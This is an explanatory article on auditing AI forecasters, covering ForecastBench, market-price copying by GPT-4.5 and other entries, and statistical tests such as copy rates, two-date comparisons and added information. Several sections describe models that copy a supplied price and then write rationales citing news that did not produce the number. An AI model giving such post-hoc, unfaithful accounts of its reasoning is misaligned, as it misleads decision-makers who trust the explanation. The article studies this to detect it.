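# Auditing whether an AI forecaster reasons from evidence or copies a supplied probability

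## What an AI forecaster is given, and what counts as copying

An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. Suppose someone asks a model in early September, "Will the central bank cut its interest rate before the end of the year?" The prompt contains the question, a line stating that a prediction market puts the chance at 60%, and four news articles. The articles cover a low inflation reading, a speech in which the bank's governor urged patience, a survey of economists and a report on wages. The model returns 61% and two paragraphs of reasoning, which discuss the inflation reading and the speech and conclude that a cut is slightly more likely than not.

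An auditor wants to know whether the model reached 61% by weighing the articles or by adding a point to the market's 60% and writing two paragraphs to justify the result. The market's number is the *signal*, a ready-made probability that the model could return with no further work. Everything else that bears on the outcome is *evidence*, whether it is in the prompt or the model learned it in training (for example, how often central banks cut rates in similar conditions). The model's written reasoning is the *rationale*.

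### Prices, scores and log-odds

A prediction market sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability because of how traders respond when they disagree with the price. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) explains that someone who believes the chance is 70% should buy as long as the contract costs less than 70 cents, and if enough people find the price too low, their buying drives it up.

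*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews the dispute over what exactly a market price measures. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed in 2006 that under one common assumption about risk (logarithmic utility), the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's budget. Manski, in the same year, assumed traders who are indifferent to risk, and in his model the price only narrows the average belief to a range. If everyone in that model stakes the same sum, a price of 60 cents means that 60% of traders put the chance above 60% and the other 40% put it below, so the average belief could lie anywhere from 36% to 84%. In practice, most people treat the price as a probability despite this uncertainty.

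The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 61% forecast scores (0.61 − 1)² = 0.1521 if the bank cuts and 0.61² = 0.3721 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

When the true chance is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting their real belief, and being one percentage point off adds only 0.0001. The q(1 − q) term comes from chance, so no forecaster can reduce it, and it varies a great deal between questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. So an average Brier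 score of, say, 0.08 means little without the market price's score on the same questions.

Percentage points measure changes in belief poorly near 0 and 100%, so much of the analysis uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 50% is 0, 60% is 0.405 and 61% is 0.447. Moving from 60% to 61% adds about 0.04, while moving from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 because the odds roughly double. Log-odds also turn Bayes' rule into addition. If an article is three times as likely to appear when the bank is going to cut as when it isn't, it adds ln 3, about 1.10, and moves a forecaster from 60% to 82%. This addition is correct only for evidence not already reflected in the starting probability. If traders had read the article before the price settled at 60 cents, adding it would count it twice.

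### ForecastBench

Much of the published evidence about copying comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Every two weeks, the institute releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

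Market questions, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from public time series. One such question is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average.

For each market question, the institute records the platform's crowd forecast on the day it builds the question set. This forecast is called the freeze value. Polymarket supplies a trading price, while Metaculus, which is not a market, supplies an aggregate of its users' forecasts. Both serve the same purpose in a prompt, so "price" can refer to either. Karger and colleagues also use "freeze value" for the latest reading on a dataset question, such as a chess player's rating, but a rating is data, not a probability that a model could return as its answer. The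 institute builds the set ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time for surveying human forecasters, so the freeze value is ten days old at the deadline. AI teams receive the set 24 hours before the deadline.

Karger and colleagues gave their models the question alone or added news articles, the freeze value (the market price), or both. All the top-performing models had the freeze value. On market questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to reason step by step, improved from 0.133 without the freeze value to 0.107 with it. On dataset questions, where there was no crowd probability to use, it scored 0.138 both times. Adding news to the freeze value did not help (0.112 on market questions). The comparison covers only 76 market forecasts, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a later forecasting system,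 also rates the market price as the most powerful single input on market questions.

Whether a model saw the price depends on which leaderboard one is reading:

- On the Baseline board, models get no market forecast and no tools.
- On the Tournament board, the institute's own runs include the freeze value in the prompt. Outside teams can use any method, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, invite them to give their models whatever information they choose.
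- The Preliminary board ranks new entrants on dataset questions only, so market prices don't come into it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the published forecasts, reports that FRI plans to retire the Baseline board. Auditors would lose the one ranking where a supplied price cannot explain a good score on market questions. The paper also notes that outside teams do not publish their prompts. For many strong entries, the public cannot tell whether the model had the freeze value, a fresher price that it looked up itself, or neither.

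*How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that models in the institute's own Tournament runs had the price but no access to news. Apart from what the model learned in training, it had little to weigh against the price, so it is perhaps unsurprising that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost identical to the prices in its prompts. The central-bank prompt is closer to Prophet Arena, the benchmark that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes, where models get both news sources and market data. Most models' forecasts stay close to the market there too.

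### Defining copying

A model copies when its forecast follows the supplied probability and would not change if relevant new evidence changed. For example, if the prompt gave 40% instead of 60%, a copied forecast would drop too, but if the prompt kept the 60% and the news were rewritten, the forecast would stay the same. Closeness to the supplied probability is not enough to define copying, because a model that reasons from the evidence often ends up close to it as well. Dominus counts near-matches but notes that they show only resemblance and don't establish how the model reached its forecast.

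Evidence is relevant if it would change the forecast of a competent forecaster who already knew the market price. An article that every trader read last week doesn't qualify, so a model that ignores it may be right to do so. Copying describes a particular forecast more than a model. The same model might copy the price on an obscure question about Polish coalition politics but reason from evidence about an election it has plenty of information on. It might also copy partially, ignoring mild news but responding to dramatic news.

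Several other behaviors look like copying from the outside. A forecaster may work from the articles without using the price and still reach a similar number, as one would expect if the traders read the same articles. It may also start from the price and adjust it for whatever the market seems to have missed. If the market has missed little, the adjustment is small.

A forecaster can also defer to the market price for a stated reason, for example that the market is heavily traded and the articles contain nothing the traders don't already know. Its forecast may then match the market's exactly, but this differs from copying because the forecaster would stop deferring if the reason no longer held.

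Post-hoc justification means giving reasons to fit a number that was already fixed, whether by the market price, a base rate or a first guess. It is easy to confuse with copying because the two often occur together, but a model can copy without it. For example, a model that returned 60% with the sentence "I have repeated the market price" would be copying with a *faithful* rationale, meaning one that reports the inputs and steps that actually determined the forecast.

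### Four forecasters who all answer 61%

Go back to the central bank, with the price at 60%, and imagine four forecasters who each answer 61%.

The copier adds one percentage point to any price it sees, then cites the inflation reading and the governor's speech as its reasons, which is also post-hoc justification. The independent forecaster ignores the price and gets 61% from the articles. The adjuster starts at 60%, judges that the wage report is slightly newer than the price, and moves up by 0.04 in log-odds, to about 61%. The deferrer explains that the market is heavily traded and that the articles contain nothing traders don't already know. It takes the 60% and adds a point because traders want a small discount for tying up their money until December.

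Here is what each would answer if something in the prompt were different. The numbers are invented, but they follow from the descriptions.

| | Price reads 40%, same articles | No price in the prompt | Governor rules out a cut, price still reads 60% | Market turns out to have almost no traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 41% | nothing to follow | 61% | 61% |
| Independent | 61% | 61% | about 5% | 61% |
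| Adjuster | 41% | 51%, starting from even odds | about 5% | 61% |
| Deferrer | 41% | own estimate, say 55% | about 5% | own estimate, say 55% |

Changing the price distinguishes only the independent forecaster. The copier, the adjuster and the deferrer all drop to 41%, although the adjuster and the deferrer are reasoning well. Only the governor's announcement separates the copier from the other three. The news about thin trading matters to the deferrer because it removes that forecaster's stated reason for trusting the price.

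Real forecasters, including humans, mix these habits. The superforecasters in FRI's comparison (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) also had the freeze values, and Dominus found one rationale that reads "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Readers can't tell from that sentence whether the forecaster deferred to the market, considered an adjustment and decided against it, or reached 36% independently.

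### Why it matters when the score is the same

All four forecasters get the same Brier score on the central-bank question. A client who trusts the market and wants a number for that question loses nothing by asking the copier, but copying causes problems in other uses.

Copying a market's probability fails most obviously on questions that have no market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and looks to AI forecasters to answer the rest, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The post holds that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds. A copier's record on market questions is no evidence of how well it would forecast questions without a market.

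A supplied market price can be a poor forecast because it is old or because it never contained any information. Across 3,175 resolved market questions, Dominus finds a Brier score of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due, so using a price ten days old made the score about 10% worse. Bastani and colleagues similarly note that the copying models would have done better by checking the current price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a Manifold market with no bets displays the probability its creator set at the start, which is 50% by default.

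Someone with an interest in the forecast could also buy contracts to push the price up. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) argues that markets resist this, since anyone who notices the mispricing can profit by trading against it. That seems right for a busy market with time to correct itself, but less so for a thinly traded one if the forecasting system takes its price at a single, predictable moment. A model that copies the price would repeat the manipulated figure and still give two paragraphs of reasons for it, while a model that weighs the articles has some chance of disagreeing.

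Copies also cause double counting. If an analyst starts from even odds and treats a market price of 60% and an AI forecast of 61% as independent evidence, the log-odds add up to 0.405 + 0.447 = 0.852, or 70%. If the forecast is a copy of the price, there is only one piece of evidence, and the answer should stay near 60%. Averaging the two gives 60.5%, a smaller error, but leaves the analyst thinking that a second opinion has confirmed the first. When a forecast does contain independent information, combining it with the market price can improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on MarketLiquid, a benchmark where the market was more accurate than the model, a mixture giving the model about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone.

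Copying also complicates claims about ability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were level with superforecasters and that one of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considers these questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. A score that a model could get by repeating the market price does not demonstrate such judgment. Paleka and colleagues call such comparisons potentially circular, because a model that has the human forecasts can "match" humans by returning them. The problem is worse for questions that are still open. In its original design, ForecastBench provisionally scores those against the platform's latest crowd forecast,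 so a model that retrieves and submits a recent crowd forecast is giving nearly the same number it will be scored against.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection and says that copying reveals nothing about a model's own forecasting capability. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument's validity doesn't depend on its source. The argument does not show that any particular leader copies. FRI says Cassi's system retrieves recent information and combines the forecasts of several models, and the humans it outranked had the freeze values too. But the margins are now small enough that the source of the accuracy matters. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a gap well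 within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

People also act on the rationales. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* lists the ability to explain a forecast among these systems' attractions, because an explanation helps persuade decision-makers to take the forecast seriously. A minister who reads two paragraphs on inflation and wages will reasonably believe that they produced the 61%, and will expect the forecast to change when they do.

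### The price is evidence too

Relying on the price is not in itself an error, because a price is evidence in the everyday sense, and often the best evidence in the prompt. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd forecasts generally matched the rates at which events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which markets often matched or beat polls on identical questions. A forecaster who ignored the price to look independent would usually forecast worse. The price still gets a separate word here because, unlike an inflation report, it is already in the form of an answer.

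Paleka and colleagues accept this and propose a benchmark that openly gives models the market data and measures their edge over the crowd. Human forecasters can also see the crowd's number before they make their own, and they have an incentive to beat it. How far a rational forecaster should move towards a price depends on what else the forecaster knows, and one with four ordinary news articles may well be right to move nearly all the way. In that case, an auditor has no reason to mark down a forecast of 61% because the price is 60%, but does have reason to question a 61% forecast made the morning after the governor rules out a cut.

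## How closely the forecasts match the price

An auditor who has only a list of forecasts and the matching market prices can still measure how close the two are. This takes no access to the model and no help from the team that built it, so it is the easiest audit to run, and it has produced most of the public figures on copying. It uses four statistics:

- The correlation is 1 when forecasts and prices lie on a perfect rising straight line and about 0 when they are unrelated.
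- Exact matches are forecasts identical to the price.
- The median deviation is the middle value of the gaps between forecast and price, |f − p|, once the auditor has sorted them by size.
- The copy rate is the share of forecasts with a gap no larger than some threshold, usually half a percentage point.

The median deviation and the copy rate measure the same gaps between forecast and price, so the median deviation is the threshold at which the copy rate reaches 50%.

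The statistics can give very different results for the same forecaster. The copier in the central-bank example adds one point to every price. Its forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the price but never match it exactly, and its copy rate is 0% at a threshold of half a point and 100% at a threshold of one point. A model that moved every price a fifth of the way towards 50% would also have a correlation of 1, even though it would turn a price of 90% into a forecast of 82%.

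### GPT-4.5 and the other ForecastBench entries

The best-known figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post. GPT-4.5 led the ForecastBench ranking on market questions, ahead of several newer models, and Bastani and colleagues offered copying as the explanation. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was 0.5 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues write that "multiple LLMs" copy in this way, but they give figures only for GPT-4.5.

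*The Copier Line*, published by the pseudonymous Dominus in August 2026, extended the comparison to 531 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. It is a forum post, but it explains the method and links the code, so readers can recompute the figures. Of the 531 sets, 77 (about 15%) correlate with the market price above 0.95 and 9 above 0.99, so GPT-4.5's 0.994 is unusual. The share above 0.95 is probably higher among entries that were given a price, since the Institute also publishes runs of its own models without one.

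Some of the top 30 entries make forecasts very close to the price. Dominus finds that 67% of red-lizard's forecasts fall within half a point of it. The share is 58% for blue-turtle and between 41% and 47% for each of green-plant, blue-croc, big-green-leaf and the voicetree-axiom entries. These are anonymous outside submissions with unpublished prompts. Dominus could match names for only 106 of the 273 leaderboard rows, so other entries may match the price just as often.

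### Prophet Arena and two other comparisons

On Prophet Arena, every model receives the same news and the same prices from Kalshi, a prediction exchange. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* plots the models' probabilities against the market's for markets that resolved Yes. Most models stay close to the market's probability, which the paper attributes to the prices in the prompt. GPT-5 and Grok 4 track the market across the whole range, but Llama 4 Scout rarely gives a forecast near 100%, even when the market price is that high. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes goes slightly above the market when the price is around 50 or 60%, but it also avoids the extremes.

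The models' forecasts also differ from one another. The paper measures the average distance between each pair of models' forecasts. The second-largest distance is between Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models from the same family with the same inputs. If both had returned the market price, that distance would be zero. The GPT-5 variants' forecasts are close together, but shared training could explain this as easily as shared reliance on the market.

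Football forecasts show a similar pattern. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents with web access forecast all 104 matches, and their win probabilities were close to those implied by the betting odds. Gemini followed the odds least closely and rarely cited them. The best agent scored 0.471 on the paper's version of the Brier score, against 0.469 for the market. The paper concludes that the agents recover the market's information without systematically exceeding it. They could have recovered that information by reading the odds, or by reading the same team news and past results as bettors.

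*TimeSeek* (2026) instead correlates each model's errors with the market's, measuring error as the distance between the forecast or price and the outcome. A model that always returned the price would have a correlation of 1. The models range from 0.19 (Intellect-3) to 0.41 (Grok), which is strong evidence against wholesale copying. Some of this correlation may not come from the price, because a surprising result gives every forecaster a large error. A low correlation also doesn't show that a model forecasts well. Intellect-3 has the lowest, yet it forecasts poorly on questions the market prices near 50%.

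### Why a high correlation does not prove copying

Suppose that public information supports a correct log-odds for each question, and that these log-odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of s = 2. About two-thirds of the questions then have a correct probability between 12% and 88%. The market estimates the correct log-odds, and a model that never sees the price estimates them from news articles. Their errors are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of n.

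The market and the model share only the correct log-odds, so their covariance is s². Each set of estimates has a variance of s² + n². The correlation between them is

r = s² / (s² + n²).

With n = 0.5, an error large enough to turn 50% into 62%, r is 4/4.25, or about 0.94. With n = 0.2, it is 4/4.04, or about 0.99. The model's forecasts and the market's prices therefore correlate almost perfectly even though neither is based on the other. If the model and the traders also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same misleading article, the correlation rises further, still without copying.

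To match GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994 in this example, a forecaster's errors would have to be about 0.155, or roughly four percentage points on a question with even odds. An auditor can ask whether the model is plausibly that accurate on its own. The models in the Institute's runs almost certainly are not, because they are far less accurate without the price. The correlation is strong evidence of copying only in combination with that lower accuracy.

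The correlation also depends on which questions the auditor includes. Dominus reports that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A bell curve of log-odds would need a standard deviation of about 4.4 to contain that many near-certain questions. With that standard deviation and the same error of 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.99, up from 0.94. The correlation rises because more of the questions are easy to predict, even though the forecasters are no more accurate and no less independent.

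### What exact matches add

An independent forecaster can get close to a price through skill, but it can match the exact digits only by luck. Suppose the price is 37.4% and the independent model with an error of 0.5 reports its forecasts to a tenth of a point. It will answer 37.4% about once in 400 times, while a model that repeats the price will do so every time. A few such matches are much stronger evidence of copying than a correlation of 0.99.

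A match at 60% or 2% is weaker evidence of copying than a match at 37.4%, because forecasters often round and many will reach those numbers unaided. How strongly GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches suggest copying therefore depends on which prices it matched. If most were figures like 37.4%, the model almost certainly took them from the prompt. If most were 1% or 2%, a forecaster that had not seen the prices might have produced a fair number of them. Bastani and colleagues do not give the breakdown.

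Even a long run of exact matches shows only that the forecasts came from the price, not whether the model had a good reason to use it. The deferrer in the central-bank example had a good reason, and its forecast would match the price exactly if it did not add a point for the traders' discount. Checking for exact matches can also miss copying, since a model may round the price or add a point to it.

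### Near-certain questions and the choice of threshold

Half a percentage point is a small gap when the price is 50% but a large one when it is 2%. The table below gives the chance that the independent model from the example, with s = 2 and n = 0.5, will produce a forecast within a given distance of a price it had no access to.

| Market price | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 5 points |
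|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% | 25% | 58% |
| 2% | 27% | 52% | 76% | 94% |

If half the questions had a price of 50% and the other half a price of 2%, this model would have a copy rate of about 15% at the usual threshold. With a threshold of one point, the rate would be 28%, and with two points, over 40%. Dominus likewise warns that copy rates rise steeply as the threshold widens, and uses half a point only because the Institute had used it for GPT-4.5, not because that distance distinguishes copies from other forecasts.

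The 67% for red-lizard is far above 15%, but at a price of 0.5% the independent model lands within half a point 71% of the time. A question set with enough prices that low could therefore produce 67% without copying. Dominus does not split the quoted rates by price, so they can't rule this out, although that many low prices seem unlikely for an entry that answered the normal ForecastBench questions.

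Auditors can avoid most of the problem by counting only questions with a price between, say, 10% and 90%, or by reporting a separate copy rate for each price range. They can also compare the entry with a model that answered the same questions without seeing the price. If that model's forecasts are within half a point of the price on 20% of the questions, then about 20% agreement can be expected without copying, and the auditor can compare the 67% with that. Reporting the copy rate at several thresholds also helps, because a model that repeats prices will have many forecasts exactly at the price, or at a fixed distance from it if the model always adds a point, while an independent model's gaps will spread out smoothly.

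### Comparing forecasts with an old price and a new one

The market price may move in the ten days between the freeze and the due date, and the difference between the two prices can help an auditor work out where a forecast came from.

Suppose the central-bank market was at 60% when the Institute built the question set and is at 72% on the due date. A forecast of 61% suggests that the model used the price in its prompt. A forecast of 71% suggests that it looked up the current price or read whatever news moved the market. To put this on a scale, the auditor can divide the distance from the old price to the forecast by the distance from the old price to the new one, all in log-odds:

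position = (L(f) − L(old)) / (L(new) − L(old)), where L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A position of 0 means the forecast equals the old price, and a position of 1 means it equals the new price. The 61% forecast has a position of 0.08, the 71% forecast 0.91, and a forecast of 66% about 0.48. The auditor should look at the spread of positions instead of the average, because a model that used the old price on half the questions and the new price on the other half would average 0.5 even though none of its forecasts had a position near 0.5.

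Closeness to the old price is the stronger evidence of copying. A well-informed forecaster has little reason to agree with a price the market has since moved away from, so a model that does so on many questions probably took the number from the prompt. The main alternative explanation is that the model's news also stopped on the day the price was frozen. Closeness to the new price is harder to interpret because recent articles would lead an independent forecaster there too. An exact match, such as a forecast of 71.8% when the live price is 71.8%, suggests that the model looked up the price.

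The test needs questions on which the price moved clearly, so a market that stays at 2% for ten days contributes nothing. It also can't distinguish copying from sensible use of the price. A forecaster that starts from the old price and finds no important news will stay near it, which may be right if the market's move was only noise.

The Institute put the price in GPT-4.5's prompt and gave the model no tools, so the source of the price was clear. The test is more useful for outside teams, which can search for prices themselves. Bastani and colleagues warned in a footnote that more capable models might find relevant markets without being told to.

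Dominus had both prices but used them to compare their accuracy, not to trace where each entry's forecasts came from. The post also says that an outside entry may have pulled a live price at submission, which contradicts its statement elsewhere that no participant saw the price on the due date. If a team had web access and didn't publish its prompts, nobody outside the team can know whether it saw that price.

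### Good Judgment's charge

In April 2026 Good Judgment repeated the GPT-4.5 figures under the heading "Some AI systems are copying the answer key". It added that it would be surprising if other entrants had not started pulling live prices at submission, but offered no evidence that any had. When the Institute announced parity between AI systems and superforecasters in July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* pointed out that the announcement didn't mention the GPT-4.5 finding. The company wrote that whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices "remains entirely unexplored".

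Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it gains if clients doubt AI forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's description of the search step in Cassi's leading system does not say whether the search returns market prices. Such a system could pick up a price along with the news, or it could filter prices out.

The outside evidence that Good Judgment cites is a Financial Times test of an AI system on Federal Reserve rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the system did about as well as the market, and in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting it acknowledged having "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Relying on the price isn't the same as repeating it, and before the September 2025 meeting the system's forecast for a rate cut dipped below 90% while the market was in the low 90s. As far as Good Judgment's account indicates, the system was not one of the ForecastBench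 leaders, so the test doesn't show how those systems use the price.

"Entirely unexplored" is also unfair to the Institute, which was the source of the GPT-4.5 figures. In its October 2025 post, the Institute also warned that copying works but reveals little about underlying ability, and directed readers to the Baseline board for models that aren't given the price. Good Judgment itself had said in April that the Institute was more open about the benchmark's limits than most people who cite the results. Dominus goes further, writing that the Institute had already disclosed every effect described in *The Copier Line* and that the problem is how other people use the scores.

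The charge does hold for the particular systems at the top. Dominus's copy rates, published four weeks after *Not So Fast*, show that several high-ranking anonymous entries stay very close to the market, but none of the quoted rates is for Cassi. Anyone with the published forecasts and both sets of prices could run the two-date test on Cassi's entries. An auditor would need the system's logs, or the chance to rerun it with different inputs, to find out whether its search step retrieved a price and what the models did with it.

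## What the forecast adds to the price

The distance between a forecast and the market price shows little about whether the forecaster improved on the price. A model that usually ends up three points from the market could be correcting the market's mistakes or adding its own. Once the questions have resolved, an auditor can find out which by testing whether the price and the model's forecast together predict the outcomes better than the price alone. This test still requires no access to the model, but it requires many resolved questions.

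### The copier's score

The simplest version of the test compares a forecaster with someone who submits the price unchanged. ForecastBench already does most of the calculation. For each market question, its software takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. A negative difference means that the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard converts the average difference, d, into an index on which higher is better:

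index = 100 × (1 − √(market's average Brier score + d)).

In August 2026, Dominus put the market's average score at 0.0769. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have d = 0 and an index of 72.26. One who only copied the freeze value would score 0.0076 worse and have an index of 70.93. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 are at or below that index. The superforecaster median (75.6) and Cassi's best entry (76.6) are above it.

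The copier's score changes as more questions resolve. If the market did badly on the newly resolved questions, the copier's average Brier score rises and every index falls. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts. An index is therefore informative only alongside the copier's score for the same date.

Dominus also tested each of 527 entries separately, redrawing the entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average difference depended on a few lucky or unlucky ones. With 527 tests, some entries will look good by chance, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries score significantly below the price and none significantly above it.

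Dominus describes the 442 entrants as worse than the price they were given, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which they were not given. An entrant that copied the freeze value exactly would fall short of the due-date price by 0.0076 on average and, given enough questions, would be counted among the 442. The comparison with 70.93 is fairer to the entrants but has no significance test.

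Before the correction, the two best entries beat the market. Cassi's May 2026 entry has d = −0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median has d = −0.0173 (p = 0.017). With 527 tests, a p-value of 0.004 remains significant after the correction only if at least 42 other entries do too. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited as its human comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

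### Why subtracting the price changes no ranking

A benchmark designer might hope to reward independent forecasting by ranking entrants on their edge over the market. If everyone answers the same questions, a forecaster's average edge is

(average Brier score of the price) − (average Brier score of the forecaster).

The first term is the same for everyone, so ranking by edge gives the same order as ranking by Brier score.

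*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) sets out this proof and confirms it on 25 ForecastBench rounds, where the two rankings matched every time. In the July 2024 round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt, so every edge was negative. GPT-4o had the best score of the models, 0.100. It had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15, and would have scored much better by repeating it.

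When entrants answer different questions, subtracting the price can change their ranking, because it stops anyone from gaining by getting an easy set. This is a good reason for ForecastBench to subtract it, but the result still measures accuracy, which an entrant can get from the price.

### Regressing outcomes on price and forecast

Fair and Shiller proposed a more direct method in 1989 for comparing economic forecasts: use both forecasts to predict the outcome and see whether each one helps. For a yes-or-no question, the auditor fits the equation

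L(q) = a + b·L(m) + c·L(f),

where m is the market price, f is the model's forecast, q is the resulting estimate of the chance of Yes, and L again means log-odds. The software chooses the a, b and c that make the observed outcomes most probable. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the best estimate is the price itself, and statisticians say that the price *encompasses* the forecast. If b = 0.7 and c = 0.3, the forecast deserves some weight. With a price of 60% and a forecast of 80%, the combined estimate would be 67%.

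The coefficient c looks like the answer to the auditor's question, but it becomes unreliable when forecast and price nearly coincide. Write the forecast as the price plus a gap, L(f) = L(m) + g. Then

b·L(m) + c·L(f) = (b + c)·L(m) + c·g.

The outcomes determine the sum b + c fairly well, but c can be estimated only from the gap between the forecast and the price. If the model always stays within a point of the market, the gap is tiny, and very different values of c fit the outcomes about equally well. The uncertainty in c is roughly 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the forecast were unrelated to the price, where r is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds. That factor is about 3 when r is 0.94 and about 9 when r is 0.994. If the model copies the price exactly, the gap is always zero and c has no unique value.

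The coefficient c can also change even if the forecast adds the same information to the price. If a model makes its own estimate and then moves it halfway to the price in log-odds, c doubles. The added information is unchanged because anyone who knows the price can undo the move.

Vaticinus found that c was distinguishable from zero for only 18% of the 130 configurations in the July 2024 round. The researchers also split the questions into random halves and ranked the configurations by c in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 across all 25 rounds, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Overlap between the forecasts and the price added less than 30% to the uncertainty in c in these data, so a shortage of questions was probably the bigger problem.

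### Added information

The auditor can avoid most of this trouble by ignoring c and measuring how much better the whole equation predicts. This means fitting it twice, once with the price alone and once with the price and the forecast. The log-likelihood (LL) of each fit is the sum, over all questions, of the natural log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Then

added information = [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price alone)] / N,

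where N is the number of questions. The unit is the nat, the natural-log counterpart of the bit. Moving every forecast halfway to the price makes no difference to this measure because the equation can undo the move.

Suppose the price is 60% and the right probability is just over 62%. A forecast that revealed the error would add about 0.001 nats. If the right probability were 80%, it would add about 0.09 nats.

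A forecast can add information even if it is less accurate than the price. That is how the mixture in *AIA Forecaster* could beat a market that was more accurate than the model alone. The measure also does not penalize overconfidence. If a model answers 99% whenever 80% would be right, the equation scales the answer back, and the model still gets credit for the correct direction. Anyone who plans to use the forecasts without rescaling them also needs the Brier score.

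### What a useless forecast appears to add

Adding a second input never makes the equation fit the outcomes worse, and it nearly always makes the fit slightly better, even if the input is random numbers. If the forecast contains no information beyond the price, 2N times the apparent gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the apparent gain averages about 1/(2N).

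| Resolved questions (N) | Average gain from a useless forecast | Gain that 1 in 20 useless forecasts exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 nats | 0.038 nats |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 250 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

Subtracting 1/(2N) corrects the average but doesn't reduce the effect of luck, so an auditor shouldn't rank individual models on added information from one round. Vaticinus uses the measure only for groups of forecasters. An auditor with more data can also fit the equation on half of the questions and score it on the other half. A useless forecast then adds nothing on average, and usually makes the predictions slightly worse.

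The bias matters on ForecastBench because questions in recent rounds have had less time to resolve. In the Vaticinus data, the 2024 and 2025 rounds have about 250 resolved market questions each, while the 2026 rounds have between 40 and 100. Without the correction, newer models would appear to add more to the price only because fewer of their questions had resolved.

### What Vaticinus found

Vaticinus applied the measure to about 371,000 resolved forecasts from rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models in the Institute's own runs added 0.0046 nats on average before the bias correction and 0.0012 after it, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain was bias. Fitting on half the July 2024 questions and scoring on the rest gave a gain of −0.001 nats.

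The newer models were no better. Those released by mid-2024 added 0.0014 nats and those released in 2026 added −0.0024. Vaticinus estimates a decline of 0.004 nats a year, but knowing both the forecast and the price cannot leave someone with less information than knowing the price alone. The negative figure must therefore come from noise, or from a correction that is slightly too large for small rounds. The data are better evidence that the models did not improve than that they got worse.

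The Institute has released human forecasts for only one round, July 2024. On the 56 market questions superforecasters answered in that round, they added an average of 0.091 nats after the correction, while the models added −0.003. So the measure can detect added information, and the prices on those questions left room for improvement.

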